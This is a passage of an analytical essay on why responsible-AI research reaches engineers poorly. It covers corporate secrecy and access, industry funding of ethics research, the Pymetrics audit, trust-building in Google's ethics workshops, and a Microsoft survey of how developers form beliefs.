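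Tricia Griffin, an AI ethics lecturer, is also less willing to excuse developers. In Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*, she says they "realise that they have ethical agency", and that sharing the work on a system with many others does not absolve any of them. An engineer who can't postpone a launch can still email the manager the rejection rates for women and men. If it is true that nobody raises their concerns, some people who say they have no power haven't used the limited power they do have.

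Managers, too, tend to blame problems that someone else would have to fix. In the survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, business leaders cited gaps in knowledge and training far more often than a lack of executive support.

A convenient explanation can still be true. The review of 161 studies comes largely from Microsoft researchers, whom this explanation doesn't suit, yet it reports that companies neglect this work. Job data also support the explanation, and they don't depend on anyone's account of their own behaviour. In *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development*, Donig tracked jobs in "responsible tech" and found that ethics roles fell from 58% of the total in 2021 to 8% by 2025, while technical compliance jobs grew rapidly. We would expect this if companies hire for what the law requires.

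This evidence is weaker than it looks because the figures are shares of all jobs. If the total number of jobs had grown a little more than sevenfold, there would be as many ethics jobs as before. Companies may also have renamed some ethics jobs, since "AI governance" has become a popular label for the same work. The shrinking category also included diversity specialists, whose jobs companies may have cut for reasons unrelated to AI.

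Layoffs are more direct evidence that companies can be the obstacle. Several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed lost their jobs before the study began or after their interviews, and others worried they would be next. Companies short of money treated ethics as dispensable. But managers might also have cut these jobs because they thought the specialists' advice was too academic to be useful.

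## Distance from industry, access and independence

Premise 3 of the ivory tower argument is that research fits engineering badly because researchers are too far from it. Companies are responsible for some of that distance, although the phrase "ivory tower" suggests that researchers chose it. For example, an academic who wants to study a company's hiring model needs the company's permission to see it.

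### What outsiders cannot see

The hiring company knows which applicants its model rejected, who complained afterwards, which versions failed internal tests and who decided to launch anyway. An outside researcher may have only the company's marketing and accounts from a few rejected applicants. For generative AI, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* lists similar information that companies can see and outsiders mostly can't: usage logs, safety incident reports, the data used in a model's final training and internal test results.

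Companies have ordinary business reasons for secrecy. A log that shows bias or a privacy leak could help someone sue, and a competitor could learn from it. The paper calls this secrecy an "economically rational response". Some of it also protects users, since people who send a CV to an employer haven't agreed to share it with a university.

Fear of regulators may even affect what companies record. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes allegations by four Meta staff members that company lawyers advised researchers not to gather sensitive data, including data about children using virtual-reality headsets, and that Meta had deleted evidence of harm. Meta replied that any such deletions would have been to protect children's privacy. If the allegation about the lawyers is true, academics with access to Meta's files would still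 have lacked some of the evidence, because the company's researchers never collected it.

### How restricted access shapes research

Academics study what they can access, which means public models, incidents that made the news, or the few sets of chat logs that have become public. A model accessed through a developer interface may lack many of the safeguards in the consumer app. If a researcher finds stereotyped answers in that model, an engineer who works on the app might say that customers never see them. The researcher can't check this, and the engineer may conclude that academics test the wrong thing.

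Non-disclosure agreements also make employees harder to recruit for interviews and restrict what they can say, which helps explain why so many people declined to be interviewed for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. According to *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022), researchers sometimes sign these agreements themselves to get inside a company, which then limits what they can publish.

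Researchers need an employer's consent to watch people at work, and very few of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed included such observation. Testing a new method on a real product is even harder to arrange. The practitioners who tried fairness toolkits did so in an exercise, with no manager waiting for the result. Companies are only partly responsible for the lack of such research, because a few interviews are also cheaper and quicker to publish than a year with a product team.

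### Whether research from inside companies fits better

If distance causes the poor fit, researchers who work for companies should produce more useful papers, and some evidence suggests they do. *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, Das and colleagues, 2024) compared the abstracts of 391 responsible AI papers written only by company researchers with 10,408 written only by academics. The company papers concentrated on technical subjects such as explaining a model's outputs, while academics wrote more about human rights, accountability and effects on society. An engineer can probably do more with a method for explaining outputs than with a paper on human rights.

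However, the fairness toolkits that led some practitioners to change their task came from IBM and Microsoft. Companies also publish little about their products in use, although they have the data. In *Real-World Gaps*, high-risk uses made up a slightly smaller share of corporate papers than of academic ones, though companies may do more of this work privately. A scientist in a corporate laboratory can also be far from the people who ship the product. Premise 3 is more plausible if "distance" means distance from product teams, which is a problem in companies as well as universities.

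Many companies also keep their distance from the research. Ahmed and colleagues found that only 34.5% of 519 firms that had published AI research published anything on responsible AI between 2010 and 2022. More than 250 firms presented work at each of ten leading AI conferences, compared with 33 at FAccT, though FAccT is much smaller. IBM, Google and Microsoft were exceptions, publishing at rates comparable to those of elite universities. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that companies learn to use outside research partly by doing their own. If so, an engineer at another firm may have no colleague who can say which papers are worth reading.

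Ahmed and colleagues also searched more than 32 million patent citations for signs that companies build on this research. The patents cited 396 academic papers on responsible AI and 15,236 on conventional AI, a ratio of 2.6%. The study's reference ratio of responsible to conventional AI papers is 2.5%. If universities publish at about that rate, their responsible AI papers are about as likely to be cited in patents as their conventional AI papers.

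Patents are a poor measure of this kind of influence because companies don't patent decisions such as retraining a hiring model. In *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development*, Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024) found that of 1,747 responsible AI papers from 2015 to 2022, 97 (6%) were cited in a patent, while 860 (49%) had a link to public code. That code may often be the researchers' own, so a link doesn't show that anyone else used it. Papers took more than eight years on average to be cited in a patent, and FAccT only began in 2018, so it was too early to judge most of the field by its patents.

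### Industry money

The opposite worry is that the field is too close to industry. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They read the websites and CVs of tenure-track computer scientists at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, looking for funding from 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Huawei. They counted 49 of these scientists as working on AI ethics because they had published at least one paper on AI ethics or fairness since 2015.

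They could establish the funding of 33 of the 49, and 19 of those (58%) had received grants or awards from at least one of the companies. When they also counted PhD funding and past jobs, including internships, 32 of the 33 (97%) had a financial tie. If none of the other 16 had ties, the figures would fall to 39% and 65%.

The 97% figure includes ties as slight as a summer internship ten years ago, which is a weak reason to doubt someone's paper. The 58% figure is more worrying, but the share is no higher than among everyone working on AI in the same departments (48 of 83), so it doesn't suggest that companies singled out ethics researchers. The study also left out the philosophers, lawyers and sociologists who write much of the field's less technical work. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that the four universities are unusually well funded, and they don't claim that companies intended to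 distort the research.

Companies can influence a field without anyone acting dishonestly. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues describe "industrial selection", in which a company funds researchers whose honest work already suits it. Those researchers publish more and win promotion, and their approach spreads. Our hiring company could fund studies of how to explain a rejection to an applicant, but never studies of whether to screen applicants with a model at all. The literature would then be lopsided even if every paper were sound. Peer review wouldn't fix this, because reviewers only assess the papers submitted to them.

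The best recent figures come from research on social media. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature* and five other journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, through employment, collaboration or funding, that the researchers judged recent enough to call for disclosure under the journal's rules. Readers could identify a tie from the article itself in only 20%. Only 21% of authors had ties, but these included almost everyone with six or more papers in the sample.

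Papers with industry ties were especially common in research on why people share misinformation, and rare in research on how platforms behave. Industrial selection would produce this pattern, since the first topic puts more of the responsibility on users. But researchers who study sharing may also need company data more. The definition of a tie is also broad. Having once written a paper with a Microsoft employee would count, even for a study of Twitter.

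*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that funded papers in AI generally are becoming more numerous and influential, and are more insular in what they cite. Neither study measured AI ethics, so the closest figures are still those Abdalla and Abdalla collected around 2020.

### Industry's place at FAccT

Young and colleagues argue that companies have captured FAccT. In 2021 its sponsors included Google DeepMind, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and several charitable foundations. At least nine members of its steering committee listed a technology company as their affiliation, while few organisers came from civil rights or activist groups. Microsoft (2022) used its page about the 2022 conference to advertise its sponsorship, 17 accepted papers and a keynote.

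Young and colleagues think this arrangement gives work that suits companies more authority, because it appears in the same proceedings as work by the field's critics. They also think it keeps out people harmed by AI systems. They want FAccT to bring in many more activists and to help build a public register of who funds whom, as reformers in medicine have proposed. FAccT had already begun asking for more detailed funding disclosures in 2022.

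"Capture" may be too strong a word, since FAccT published the paper alleging it. Ahmed and colleagues also found that the share of papers with a company author stayed at around 20% to 23% between 2018 and 2022 at FAccT and two other responsible AI conferences, while it rose from 29% to 37% at mainstream AI conferences. But half of the 50 most-cited papers from the three responsible AI conferences had an industry author, so companies have more influence on the field than their share of papers suggests.

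### A keynote and a reply

In October 2026, academics argued about how closely they should follow AI companies. Meredith Ringel Morris, a research director at Google DeepMind, gave the opening keynote at CSCW, a conference on how people work together using computers. Prochaska (2026) recalled in a blog post, *Industrial Illusions*, that Morris asked who in the audience worked mainly in universities, and nearly every hand went up. Prochaska understood the talk to mean that scholars had to adapt to AI research led by "frontier labs" or be left behind, and took this as "an implied threat".

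Morris's own abstract, published by CSCW (2026), is milder. It proposes that the field expand to cover people's interactions with AI, and describes how academic research can "complement industrial efforts". The talk may have been sharper, since Prochaska says Morris set out to be provocative. Prochaska also thought that Morris, who had co-chaired the conference in 2016, meant well.

Scholars can study AI without accepting a company's view of it. By Prochaska's account, Morris suggested personal relationships between people and AI as one topic. *Real-World Gaps* found no papers in its sample on the risk that people become addicted to AI systems or form relationships with them. A scholar could take Morris's advice, study that risk and publish findings that Google would hate, although Google and its competitors hold most of the data.

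Prochaska's better argument is that companies now offer little in return. They used to sponsor such conferences generously and recruit at them. This year DeepMind, one of CSCW's few industry sponsors, paid between $5,000 and $10,000, and Microsoft Research had just closed its well-known Social Media Collective. If this is typical, the distance is growing partly because companies are leaving.

Prochaska also argues that companies want research that is positive or neutral about AI, and compares CSCW with CHI, a larger conference that received $50,000 from Google. In 2026, about 24% of CSCW's AI papers were critical, compared with 13% at CHI. But CHI's share was up from only 7% in 2023. AI papers also grew from 19% to 42% of CHI's programme, so critical AI papers rose from about 1% of all its papers to more than 5%. We wouldn't expect that increase if Google's funding were suppressing criticism.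 Prochaska warns that these numbers are very rough, because an AI model classified the papers from their titles and abstracts.

### Three ways to study a company's AI

The dispute is partly about what researchers should give up to get closer to companies. They can work inside a company, evaluate its product from outside with its money and cooperation, or test the product without its help.

| Arrangement | Access | Independence |
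|---|---|---|
| Embedded researcher | Best: live data, internal tests and colleagues who make the decisions | Weakest: the employer can block publication |
| Company-funded outside evaluator | Good, but only to what the company agrees to show | Partial: the evaluator runs the tests, but the company may set the questions |
| Fully independent auditor | Poor: public products, and whatever users or applicants can provide | Strongest: the company has no say over the questions or the findings |

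Researchers embedded in a company can discover problems that nobody else could, but outsiders can't tell what those researchers have left out. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues discuss a paper by Facebook employees which reported that hate speech fell after the platform banned several important accounts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no paper by Facebook on a measure that failed, so readers can't tell whether this was the company's first attempt or the first one that seemed to work. Hate speech also peaked and then declined on all platforms in that period, so some of the fall might have happened anyway.

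A company has a reason to stop its staff from publishing an unflattering paper, so such a paper is more convincing than a flattering one. We should therefore give a little less weight to the progress that Deng and colleagues report than to the neglect they report, because most of them work at Microsoft Research.

Young and colleagues' main example of a company-funded evaluation is an audit of a hiring tool sold by Pymetrics. The tool scored job applicants by how closely their results on a set of tasks resembled those of an employer's successful staff. Pymetrics paid a team at Northeastern University to audit it, defined the scope of the audit, and gave the team access to source code that an outsider would not normally see. Four of the resulting paper's eight authors, including the chief executive, were Pymetrics employees. FAccT published the paper in 2021.

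The audit checked the Pymetrics tool against the four-fifths rule, an American guideline under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 50% of men, for example, it should select at least 40% of women. The tool passed. But a tool can meet this standard and still reject more women than men, and the rule doesn't cover whether resembling the current staff is a fair reason to hire someone. Pymetrics later advertised its product as "independently audited".

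The academics disclosed the funding and the limits on what they tested, and the paper said that Pymetrics had not altered the audit's methods or results. Young and colleagues accept that a different arrangement might have produced the same result, but they doubt that anyone would have submitted the paper if the tool had failed. Their doubt is a guess, though a reasonable one. A simple safeguard would be for the company to agree in advance that the auditors will choose the questions and publish whatever they find.

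A fully independent auditor could send an employer pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. If the women's applications did worse, the auditor would have good evidence of discrimination without needing anyone's permission. But the auditor wouldn't know whether the cause was the training data, the cut-off score or a human recruiter, which engineers would need to know before they could fix the problem. Independent audits are therefore best at showing that a problem exists, while people with inside access are better placed to say what to do about it. An engineer who finds an independent audit unhelpful for fixing the problem may be right, but may still be wrong to dismiss its finding.

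Researchers have to trade independence for access mainly because companies decide who gets access. Abdalla and Abdalla suggest laws requiring companies to let unaffiliated academics analyse their systems. *Real-World Gaps* proposes a more detailed scheme for high-risk uses of AI. Companies would provide privacy-protected records through a secure connection. Verified academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under non-disclosure agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed.

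This would give independent researchers some of the access that embedded ones have, but the auditors would have to sign non-disclosure agreements, which Young and colleagues blame for gaps in the published record. Companies might also record less if outsiders could read the records, as Meta's lawyers allegedly advised. To prevent this, *Real-World Gaps* would give companies some legal protection for what they share. Lawmakers would have to draft that protection carefully, or a woman whom the hiring model unfairly rejected might be unable to rely in court on the records that prove it.

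## Epistemic trust: why engineers engage with some ethics work and dismiss other work

An engineer working on a hiring model can rerun it and see whether it rejects more women than men. Much of what an ethics researcher might add is harder to check, such as a claim that the performance reviews in the training data underrated women, or that rejected applicants give up on the profession. Testing either claim would take training the engineer doesn't have and months of work that few managers would approve, so the engineer has to decide whom to trust. One way to decide is to discount claims from people who work far from engineering, which is what the ivory tower critique amounts to.

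### Taking someone's word for it

Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that taking an expert's word can be rational. Someone with no evidence for a claim can still have good reason to believe it if they have good reason to think an expert has done the necessary inquiry, even if they couldn't follow the expert's evidence. Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes irrational to think for yourself, because a layperson who insists on it will end up with cruder beliefs than the expert's. Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example was a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. Engineers do something similar whenever they install software whose code they haven't read.

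Hardwig allowed exceptions for a layperson, who can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is giving in to pressure from colleagues. If the best experts disagree, he thought the layperson should suspend judgement or admit that their own belief has no rational basis.

The argument also covers only claims that have evidence, so it fits the factual part of an ethics claim better than the moral part. In a footnote, Hardwig mentions having written elsewhere about moral reasoning as a dialogue among presumed equals. An engineer could therefore defer to a researcher on whether the old performance reviews underrated women and still dispute whether the company is wronging anyone.

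Engineers' trust in ethics specialists depends on good will as well as competence. *Trust and Antitrust* (Baier, 1986) distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had overslept, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down, because they weren't depending on his good will. To trust someone is to give them an opportunity to harm you and be confident that they won't take it. An engineer can rely on a fairness toolkit to do arithmetic, but telling an ethics specialist "I think our model may be discriminating" takes trust, because the specialist could use the remark to hold up the launch.

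Psychologists have found that people judge experts they have never met on a similar mix of qualities. Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015), in *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, asked people to read a blog post by a fictional scientist and rate the scientist on pairs of words such as "honest" and "dishonest". In two samples, of 237 and 345 people, the ratings fell into three groups: expertise, integrity and benevolence.

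A third study found that a poor rating for one quality can lower the ratings for others. The 137 participants read short descriptions of possible authors and rated each on a seven-point scale. A university research neurologist who wanted science to benefit society scored 5.9 for expertise. Another, accused of releasing a drug for profit without properly studying its side effects, scored 4.7, although the description included no criticism of his knowledge of neurology. A lack of expertise lowered the other ratings less. A medical student in his third or fourth term scored far below a professor for expertise, but only slightly below for integrity.

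The participants were mostly young, well-educated people in Germany, and they were not recruited as engineers. If engineers react the same way, those who suspect a researcher of hostility to their industry may also underrate the researcher's knowledge.

### Seventy workshops at Google

*Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to apply these ideas to AI companies. It defines epistemic trust as the degree to which practitioners regard an ethics intervention, its content and the people running it as credible, relevant and actionable. In the paper's model, a well-designed intervention earns practitioners' trust, which leads them to take part seriously, and serious participation produces better reasoning and commitments that teams keep.

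The intervention was Moral Imagination, a workshop the researchers had developed. Between 2019 and 2025 they ran more than 70 of them with engineering, product and research teams at Google, for about 1,000 participants. Teams volunteered, usually because a team lead, product manager or other member suggested it.

Facilitators first met whoever had proposed the workshop, to learn about the project and agree on goals. They then wrote a "technomoral scenario", a story that places the team's technology in a future where its ethical consequences are plain to see. The workshop lasted one or two days and had three phases:

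1. **Reflect:** participants played the parts of users, regulators, affected communities or people trying to misuse the product, and described how it looked to them.
2. **Articulate:** the team discussed which values were at stake, whose interests the product affected, what the team was responsible for and what it was unsure about.
3. **Action:** the team wrote "Responsibility Objectives", which were specific investigations, design changes or reviews to add to its ordinary planning documents.

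At the hiring company, participants might play a rejected applicant, a recruiter and a discrimination lawyer. They might finish by promising to compare rejection rates for women over and under fifty before the next release.

Lange and colleagues analysed the scenarios, worksheets and action plans from the workshops, and notes the facilitators made at the time. Lange also observed ten workshops and interviewed facilitators and some participants. The researchers picked varied, well-documented workshops for close study and scanned the others for patterns and exceptions. In the close study they looked for "critical incidents", such as a discussion that took off, stalled or struck someone as irrelevant. They coded these incidents using five dimensions of trust, and added codes for other recurring patterns.

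### How facilitators lost the room

The result is a list of 23 "failure modes", or ways a workshop can lose people's trust. Nineteen fall under a single dimension, and the other four span several.

Under *relevance*, the main problem was abstraction. In early workshops especially, people talked about "fairness" or "autonomy" without getting to a technical choice. Some participants who had taken corporate ethics training or a college philosophy course doubted that a philosophical approach was relevant to their work. Facilitators said that tailoring the scenario mattered more than anything else they did. But a scenario set far enough in the future to show a technology's social effects could be too remote from the decisions people were making that week.

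*Authority* is about whether the facilitators and their material are credible, and facilitators could lose it with one wrong statement. Halfway through a workshop with an experienced team that ran a complex networked system, the lead facilitator made a mistake about the system's architecture. People exchanged glances, and several withdrew from the discussion. A second facilitator, who knew the technology better, acknowledged the mistake and explained why the ethical point still held despite it. The team rejoined the discussion and identified risks specific to its system. Other workshops didn't recover from such moments.

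Experiments on written science support the second facilitator's approach. *No harm in being self-corrective* reports that the public found researchers more trustworthy when they criticised their own work and said they would do better. Some surveys now treat this openness as a separate quality. *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries* measures it alongside competence, integrity and benevolence, with questions such as whether scientists are open to feedback.

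Facilitators also lost authority by using words such as "deontology" (the study of moral duties) or by seeming naive about commercial pressure. Experienced teams with little time or money were the quickest to notice naivety. The facilitators learned to acknowledge a team's constraints before asking anything of it.

The *inclusivity* failures mostly came from differences in rank. In one workshop, a senior manager took over and presented the project's ethical considerations as justifications for decisions it had already made. He posted his thoughts in the group chat while everyone was supposed to be reflecting alone. Junior staff said almost nothing. The facilitators began collecting written answers before any discussion and inviting junior staff by name to speak, and by the afternoon junior engineers were contradicting him. Teams that worked well together sometimes had a different problem,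 agreeing too quickly and discussing little.

*Agency* means that participants treat the ethical questions as their own. Sometimes they only sat and listened, particularly when facilitators spent too long on the history of philosophy. Others engaged with a problem and then passed it on, saying "that's a policy decision" or "legal would need to weigh in". Lange and colleagues count passing a problem on as a failure, and sometimes it is, but such remarks can also be true. Whether the hiring company should screen applicants with a model at all is a policy decision, and an engineer who says so may understand the company better than the facilitator does. The study's practical guide partly allows for this by telling facilitators to steer people towards what their team can influence.

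Finally, *alignment* is whether ethics seems to support the team's goals and connect with its ongoing work. Some people arrived thinking that ethics slows innovation, often after a mandatory training course or an ethics review whose recommendations were impossible to apply. Others lost interest as a launch approached. Many good discussions were never followed up. Workshops that put specific commitments into a team's planning documents showed signs of lasting attention, while those that ended in general discussion usually had little lasting effect.

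### "Ethics is subjective"

Several members of a team working on core computing infrastructure doubted that academic ethics was relevant to their work. One engineer said that "ethics is subjective" and asked whether the workshop facilitators had come to impose outside constraints on the design process. The facilitators later gathered that the hostility came from earlier corporate training, which had seemed abstract and remote from engineering. They paused to explain that the workshop wasn't meant to punish anyone and that the scenario was a chance for the team to examine its own design choices. People who had been guarded then joined in more readily.

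The facilitators answered the engineer's question without discussing the philosophy. A team would still have to think about ethics even if moral judgements express attitudes and can't be true or false, a view with serious defenders. The hiring model's rejection rates are the same whatever anyone feels about them. If it is only an opinion that the difference in rates wrongs women, it is also only an opinion that the difference is acceptable, and a company that launches the model is acting on the second opinion.

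The engineer may have meant something more practical, roughly that the facilitators' values had no more authority than the team's, so the facilitators had no right to overrule the team. A promise not to overrule anyone does answer that worry about power. This fits Baier's account well, because the engineers wanted to know what the facilitators intended to do to them before they would consider what the facilitators had to say.

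The published account describes a change of mood, so it's unclear whether the engineer still thought ethics was subjective by the end of the day. People may also relax once they hear that nothing they say will have consequences. The interviews for *Minimum Viable Ethics* suggest that this reassurance has a drawback, because the argument that most reliably changed products in those interviews was that the law required the change. Facilitators who promise to impose nothing can't use that kind of argument, at least for the day.

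### The remedies and what they cost

Lange and colleagues draw nine design principles from these failures.

| Principle | What facilitators do | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual tailoring | Build scenarios and examples from the team's own project | Abstract or irrelevant discussion |
| Non-adversarial framing | Present the workshop as the team's own inquiry, and check that members agreed to it | Ethics seeming like an attack |
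| Dual-expertise facilitation | Use people who know both ethics and the technology, or pairs who do between them | Technical mistakes and jargon |
| Structured voice distribution | Collect written answers first and invite dissent | Domination by senior staff, hasty agreement |
| Deliberative ownership | Ask questions and let the team find answers | Passive listening, passing on responsibility |
| Benevolent challenge | Question assumptions, acknowledge constraints and invite challenges in return | Offence, and an impression of naivety |
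| Goal transparency | Agree on the workshop's goals beforehand | Mismatched expectations |
| Artefact integration | Put commitments into existing planning documents | Forgotten insights |
| Scenario method framing | Explain the purpose of role-play | Role-play seeming childish |

Much of this is good advice for any meeting. The researchers admit that some of the aims conflict, and their four cross-cutting failure modes are about those conflicts. For example, a facilitator who is fluent in engineering may start to see the problem as the team does and overlook the same things. The expertise that earns a facilitator respect can also make participants defer. An exercise that gives everyone a turn to speak may feel forced.

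The most serious conflict is between trust and criticism. Facilitators earn trust partly by showing that ethics supports the team's goals. Lange and colleagues warn that if the team takes this as approval of those goals, trust can legitimise a project the workshop was supposed to question.

Suppose a facilitator persuades a team building a hiring tool to add fairness tests because they will help sell the tool to more employers. The facilitator later comes to think that the tool shouldn't be making hiring decisions at all. Saying so could destroy the trust that got the tests adopted, and the facilitator may have other workshops to run with the same people. The facilitator has more to lose by speaking up the longer the relationship has gone well.

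The workshops do invite teams to ask whether they should drop some of their aims, but none of the five episodes the study describes in detail ends with a team dropping or delaying a product. In one, a corporate restructuring changed the team's project, and the team eventually shelved its Responsibility Objectives. A visually striking presentation for the rest of the company and an internal website survived, and both got other employees talking about the ethics of the product. Lange and colleagues see this as a change in culture that outlasted the project. They may be right, but we would also expect a presentation and a website from a company that only wanted to appear ethical.

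Baier proposed that trust is morally bad to the extent that either side relies on qualities in the other that would weaken if the other knew of that reliance. Facilitators who rely on engineers' wish to build a good product can tell them so, and this will probably strengthen the wish. A manager who welcomes the workshops because the facilitators never object to a launch can't tell the facilitators that, because some would start objecting.

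Lange and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The facilitators work for the same company as the participants, so they lack an outsider's independence. Turning an ethical commitment into a planning item may reduce it to something easy to manage. And no workshop can settle a conflict between what is profitable and what is good for society.

They conclude that trust within teams is necessary but not sufficient for responsible innovation. "Necessary" seems too strong. A lawyer who calls something a legal requirement can get a product changed even if the engineers find the lawyer neither likeable nor relevant. Trust probably matters most for problems no rule covers, because somebody on the team has to raise those voluntarily.

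### How good is the evidence?

The researchers say they didn't formally evaluate the workshops' results, and they call their failure modes and principles "practitioner hypotheses". They had no comparison group and no systematic record of whether teams kept their commitments. They do write that failures of trust "correlate with diminished outcomes", but without measured outcomes this can only be their impression.

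The model is also circular. Trust is supposed to produce follow-through, but the study lists follow-up actions among the observable signs of alignment, one of the dimensions of trust. If carrying out its commitments counts as evidence that a team trusted the workshop, trust and follow-through will appear together whatever caused the follow-through. The five dimensions have a similar weakness. The researchers derived them from earlier literature and their own experience, then used them to code the incidents, so it isn't surprising that most of the failures fit.

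All the teams volunteered. Lange and colleagues argue that the failures are therefore real obstacles, since they happened even with people who were open to ethics. That is reasonable, although some team members may have had no say in volunteering. But the study doesn't show what would persuade a team that refuses to take part. Such a team might object to the facilitators' vocabulary, or it might have a launch in three weeks and a manager who thinks the exercise is a waste of money.

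All seven authors worked at Google or Google DeepMind during at least part of the research, and three own stock in the parent company. They were also assessing their own workshop, and they mention the risk of self-serving judgements. In their favour, they published a long list of their failures, including blank stares and eye-rolling, which people promoting their own work don't usually do.

The study's list of trust failures may have a subtler bias, since most items on it are things a better facilitator could fix. The study's guide gives "We don't have time for this" as a warning sign that a team is undervaluing long-term consequences, and suggests connecting ethics to the current round of work and presenting it as a way to reduce risk. Sam, an interviewee in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, heard the same words from product teams facing a launch date. A team that says this may not care enough,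 or it may care but have a manager who has given it no time. Only the first is a matter of trust, and the two are hard to tell apart from inside a workshop.

The definition blurs the same distinction by including "actionable". The engineers whom Vlasceanu and colleagues interviewed believed that certain risks were real but couldn't do anything about them, so by this definition their epistemic trust was low. It would be clearer to ask separately whether practitioners believe a claim and whether they can act on it, because better facilitators could help with belief, but only a change in the company would give the engineers more power to act.

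### Being trusted and deserving trust

Even if this account is right about what makes engineers listen, they may still listen to the wrong people. For example, two people might visit the hiring company. The first, a former engineer, knows the software, sympathises with the team about its deadline and says that deleting the column for applicants' sex will make the model fair. The second, a sociologist, misdescribes the model's architecture, uses academic jargon such as "intersectional" and says that deleting the column won't help, because other data can indicate an applicant's sex.

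The first visitor does well on relevance, authority and alignment, and offers a fix that takes five minutes, but is repeating the mistake that seven of the 11 practitioners made when they tried out fairness toolkits. The second visitor is right but fails to persuade the audience.

Of the five dimensions, authority is the most closely connected with truth, because someone who knows how a system works is more likely to be right about what it does. Still, the technical misstatement in the Google workshop was a good reason to doubt the facilitator's other remarks about the architecture, but not to dismiss an ethical point that didn't depend on it. The other dimensions mostly concern whether people will take part and follow through. A false claim can be as relevant to a team's work and as convenient for its goals as a true one, and convenience may be a reason for extra suspicion.

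Lange and colleagues set out to explain engagement, and they don't claim that their principles favor honest experts. Adopting the principles would help a charming fraud just as much. Others can exploit our trust even when we have done our due diligence, according to an interview with the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen in The Philosopher.

Hardwig's argument suggests that the engineer would do better to ask whether the person has done the relevant research, whether others who have done it agree, and whether the person would gain from being believed. The engineer could ask the third question about both visitors, since a consultant who sells quick fixes stands to gain, and so does an academic who needs another publication about biased hiring tools. Hardwig warned that a layperson asking such questions will catch only the more obvious frauds, but the questions would at least draw the engineer's attention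 away from the sociologist's vocabulary.

The engineer could also check part of the claim by retraining the model without the column and comparing the rejection rates. This might take an afternoon, and the result wouldn't depend on which visitor was more likeable.

### From workshops to published papers

The ivory tower critique is mostly about papers, and much of what the Google facilitators did isn't possible in a paper. Every reader gets the same examples, whatever they are building. The author can't notice when someone has stopped listening, or promise an angry engineer not to block the launch. If the author makes a technical mistake early on, no colleague is there to step in, and the reader may stop reading.

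Some of the findings probably apply to papers too. A paper can be too abstract or full of philosophical terms, and its author can seem ignorant of commercial life. The failures of inclusivity mostly don't apply, because a person reading alone doesn't have a manager talking over them. A paper may even have an advantage here, because a junior engineer can read it without revealing doubts about the product and can take as long as they like to decide whether it is right.

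There is also direct evidence that readers judge authors they will never meet. In studies by Hendriks and colleagues, participants had little more than a text and a few lines about its author, but they still formed opinions of the author's honesty and good will. *Evoking vigilance* describes experiments on science blogs that discussed the ethical implications of a scientist's early results. Readers inferred something about the blogger merely because the blog raised ethics. This could be awkward for AI ethics researchers, since their work requires them to discuss ethics.

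These studies used general readers and invented scientists, so their findings may not apply to engineers reading papers about their own field. Laypeople seem to care most about expertise. *An anchor in troubled times* reports a November 2020 survey in which 71% agreed that they trusted scientists because scientists are experts in their field, and 45% because their research is in the public interest. An engineer reading about a hiring model is a layperson on sociology but not on software, and may judge the whole paper by its software because that is the part they can check. This would help explain why researchers who are distant from engineering lose so much credibility, even on questions that engineering can't answer.

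Many engineers will hear about a paper from a responsible AI specialist or a colleague, and will decide whether to believe that person rather than judge the paper themselves. Hardwig described such chains, in which one person has good reason to believe a second, who has good reason to believe a third. If most research reaches product teams this way, it might be enough for an academic to convince the one person on each team who reads papers, provided that person passes the claim on accurately.

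A company or university could test much of this cheaply by giving engineers short written claims about a model, some true and some false. The study would randomly attribute each claim to a philosopher or a machine-learning engineer, and half the texts would include a small technical error irrelevant to the claim. The results would show how much the author's background and the error affected belief. They would also show whether engineers trusted true claims more often than false ones, which Lange and colleagues' workshops couldn't show.

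## What practitioners accept as evidence

An engineer who is told that a hiring model wrongs women could ask for rejection rates, a published study or the account of a woman the model rejected, and may find one of these much more convincing than the others. Research on how software engineers form beliefs gives some idea of which, although the main studies are not about ethics.

### Experience first, research papers fifth

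*Belief & Evidence in Empirical Software Engineering* (Devanbu, Zimmermann and Bird, 2016) reports a survey of 564 developers, testers and managers at Microsoft. Respondents rated their agreement with 16 claims about software on a five-point scale, then ranked what had influenced the two opinions they held most strongly. They chose personal experience 1,033 times and nearly always put it first. Peers came second, with 674 mentions, followed by mentors and managers (499) and then industry magazines. Research papers came fifth, with 257 mentions, ahead of only "other".

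Some of the resulting beliefs were sound. Respondents agreed most with the claim that code reviews reduce defects, which decades of research support. They agreed least with the claim that fixing a defect is riskier than adding a feature, although earlier studies had found good evidence that fixes are risky.

Devanbu and colleagues then checked one belief against the records of two large projects, an operating system and a web service. People on the operating system mostly thought that teams spread across distant sites wrote worse code, while people on the web service mostly thought they didn't. The records showed very little effect of distance in either project. Respondents who blamed distance mentioned time zones and the lack of face-to-face conversation, which can be a nuisance without causing more defects.

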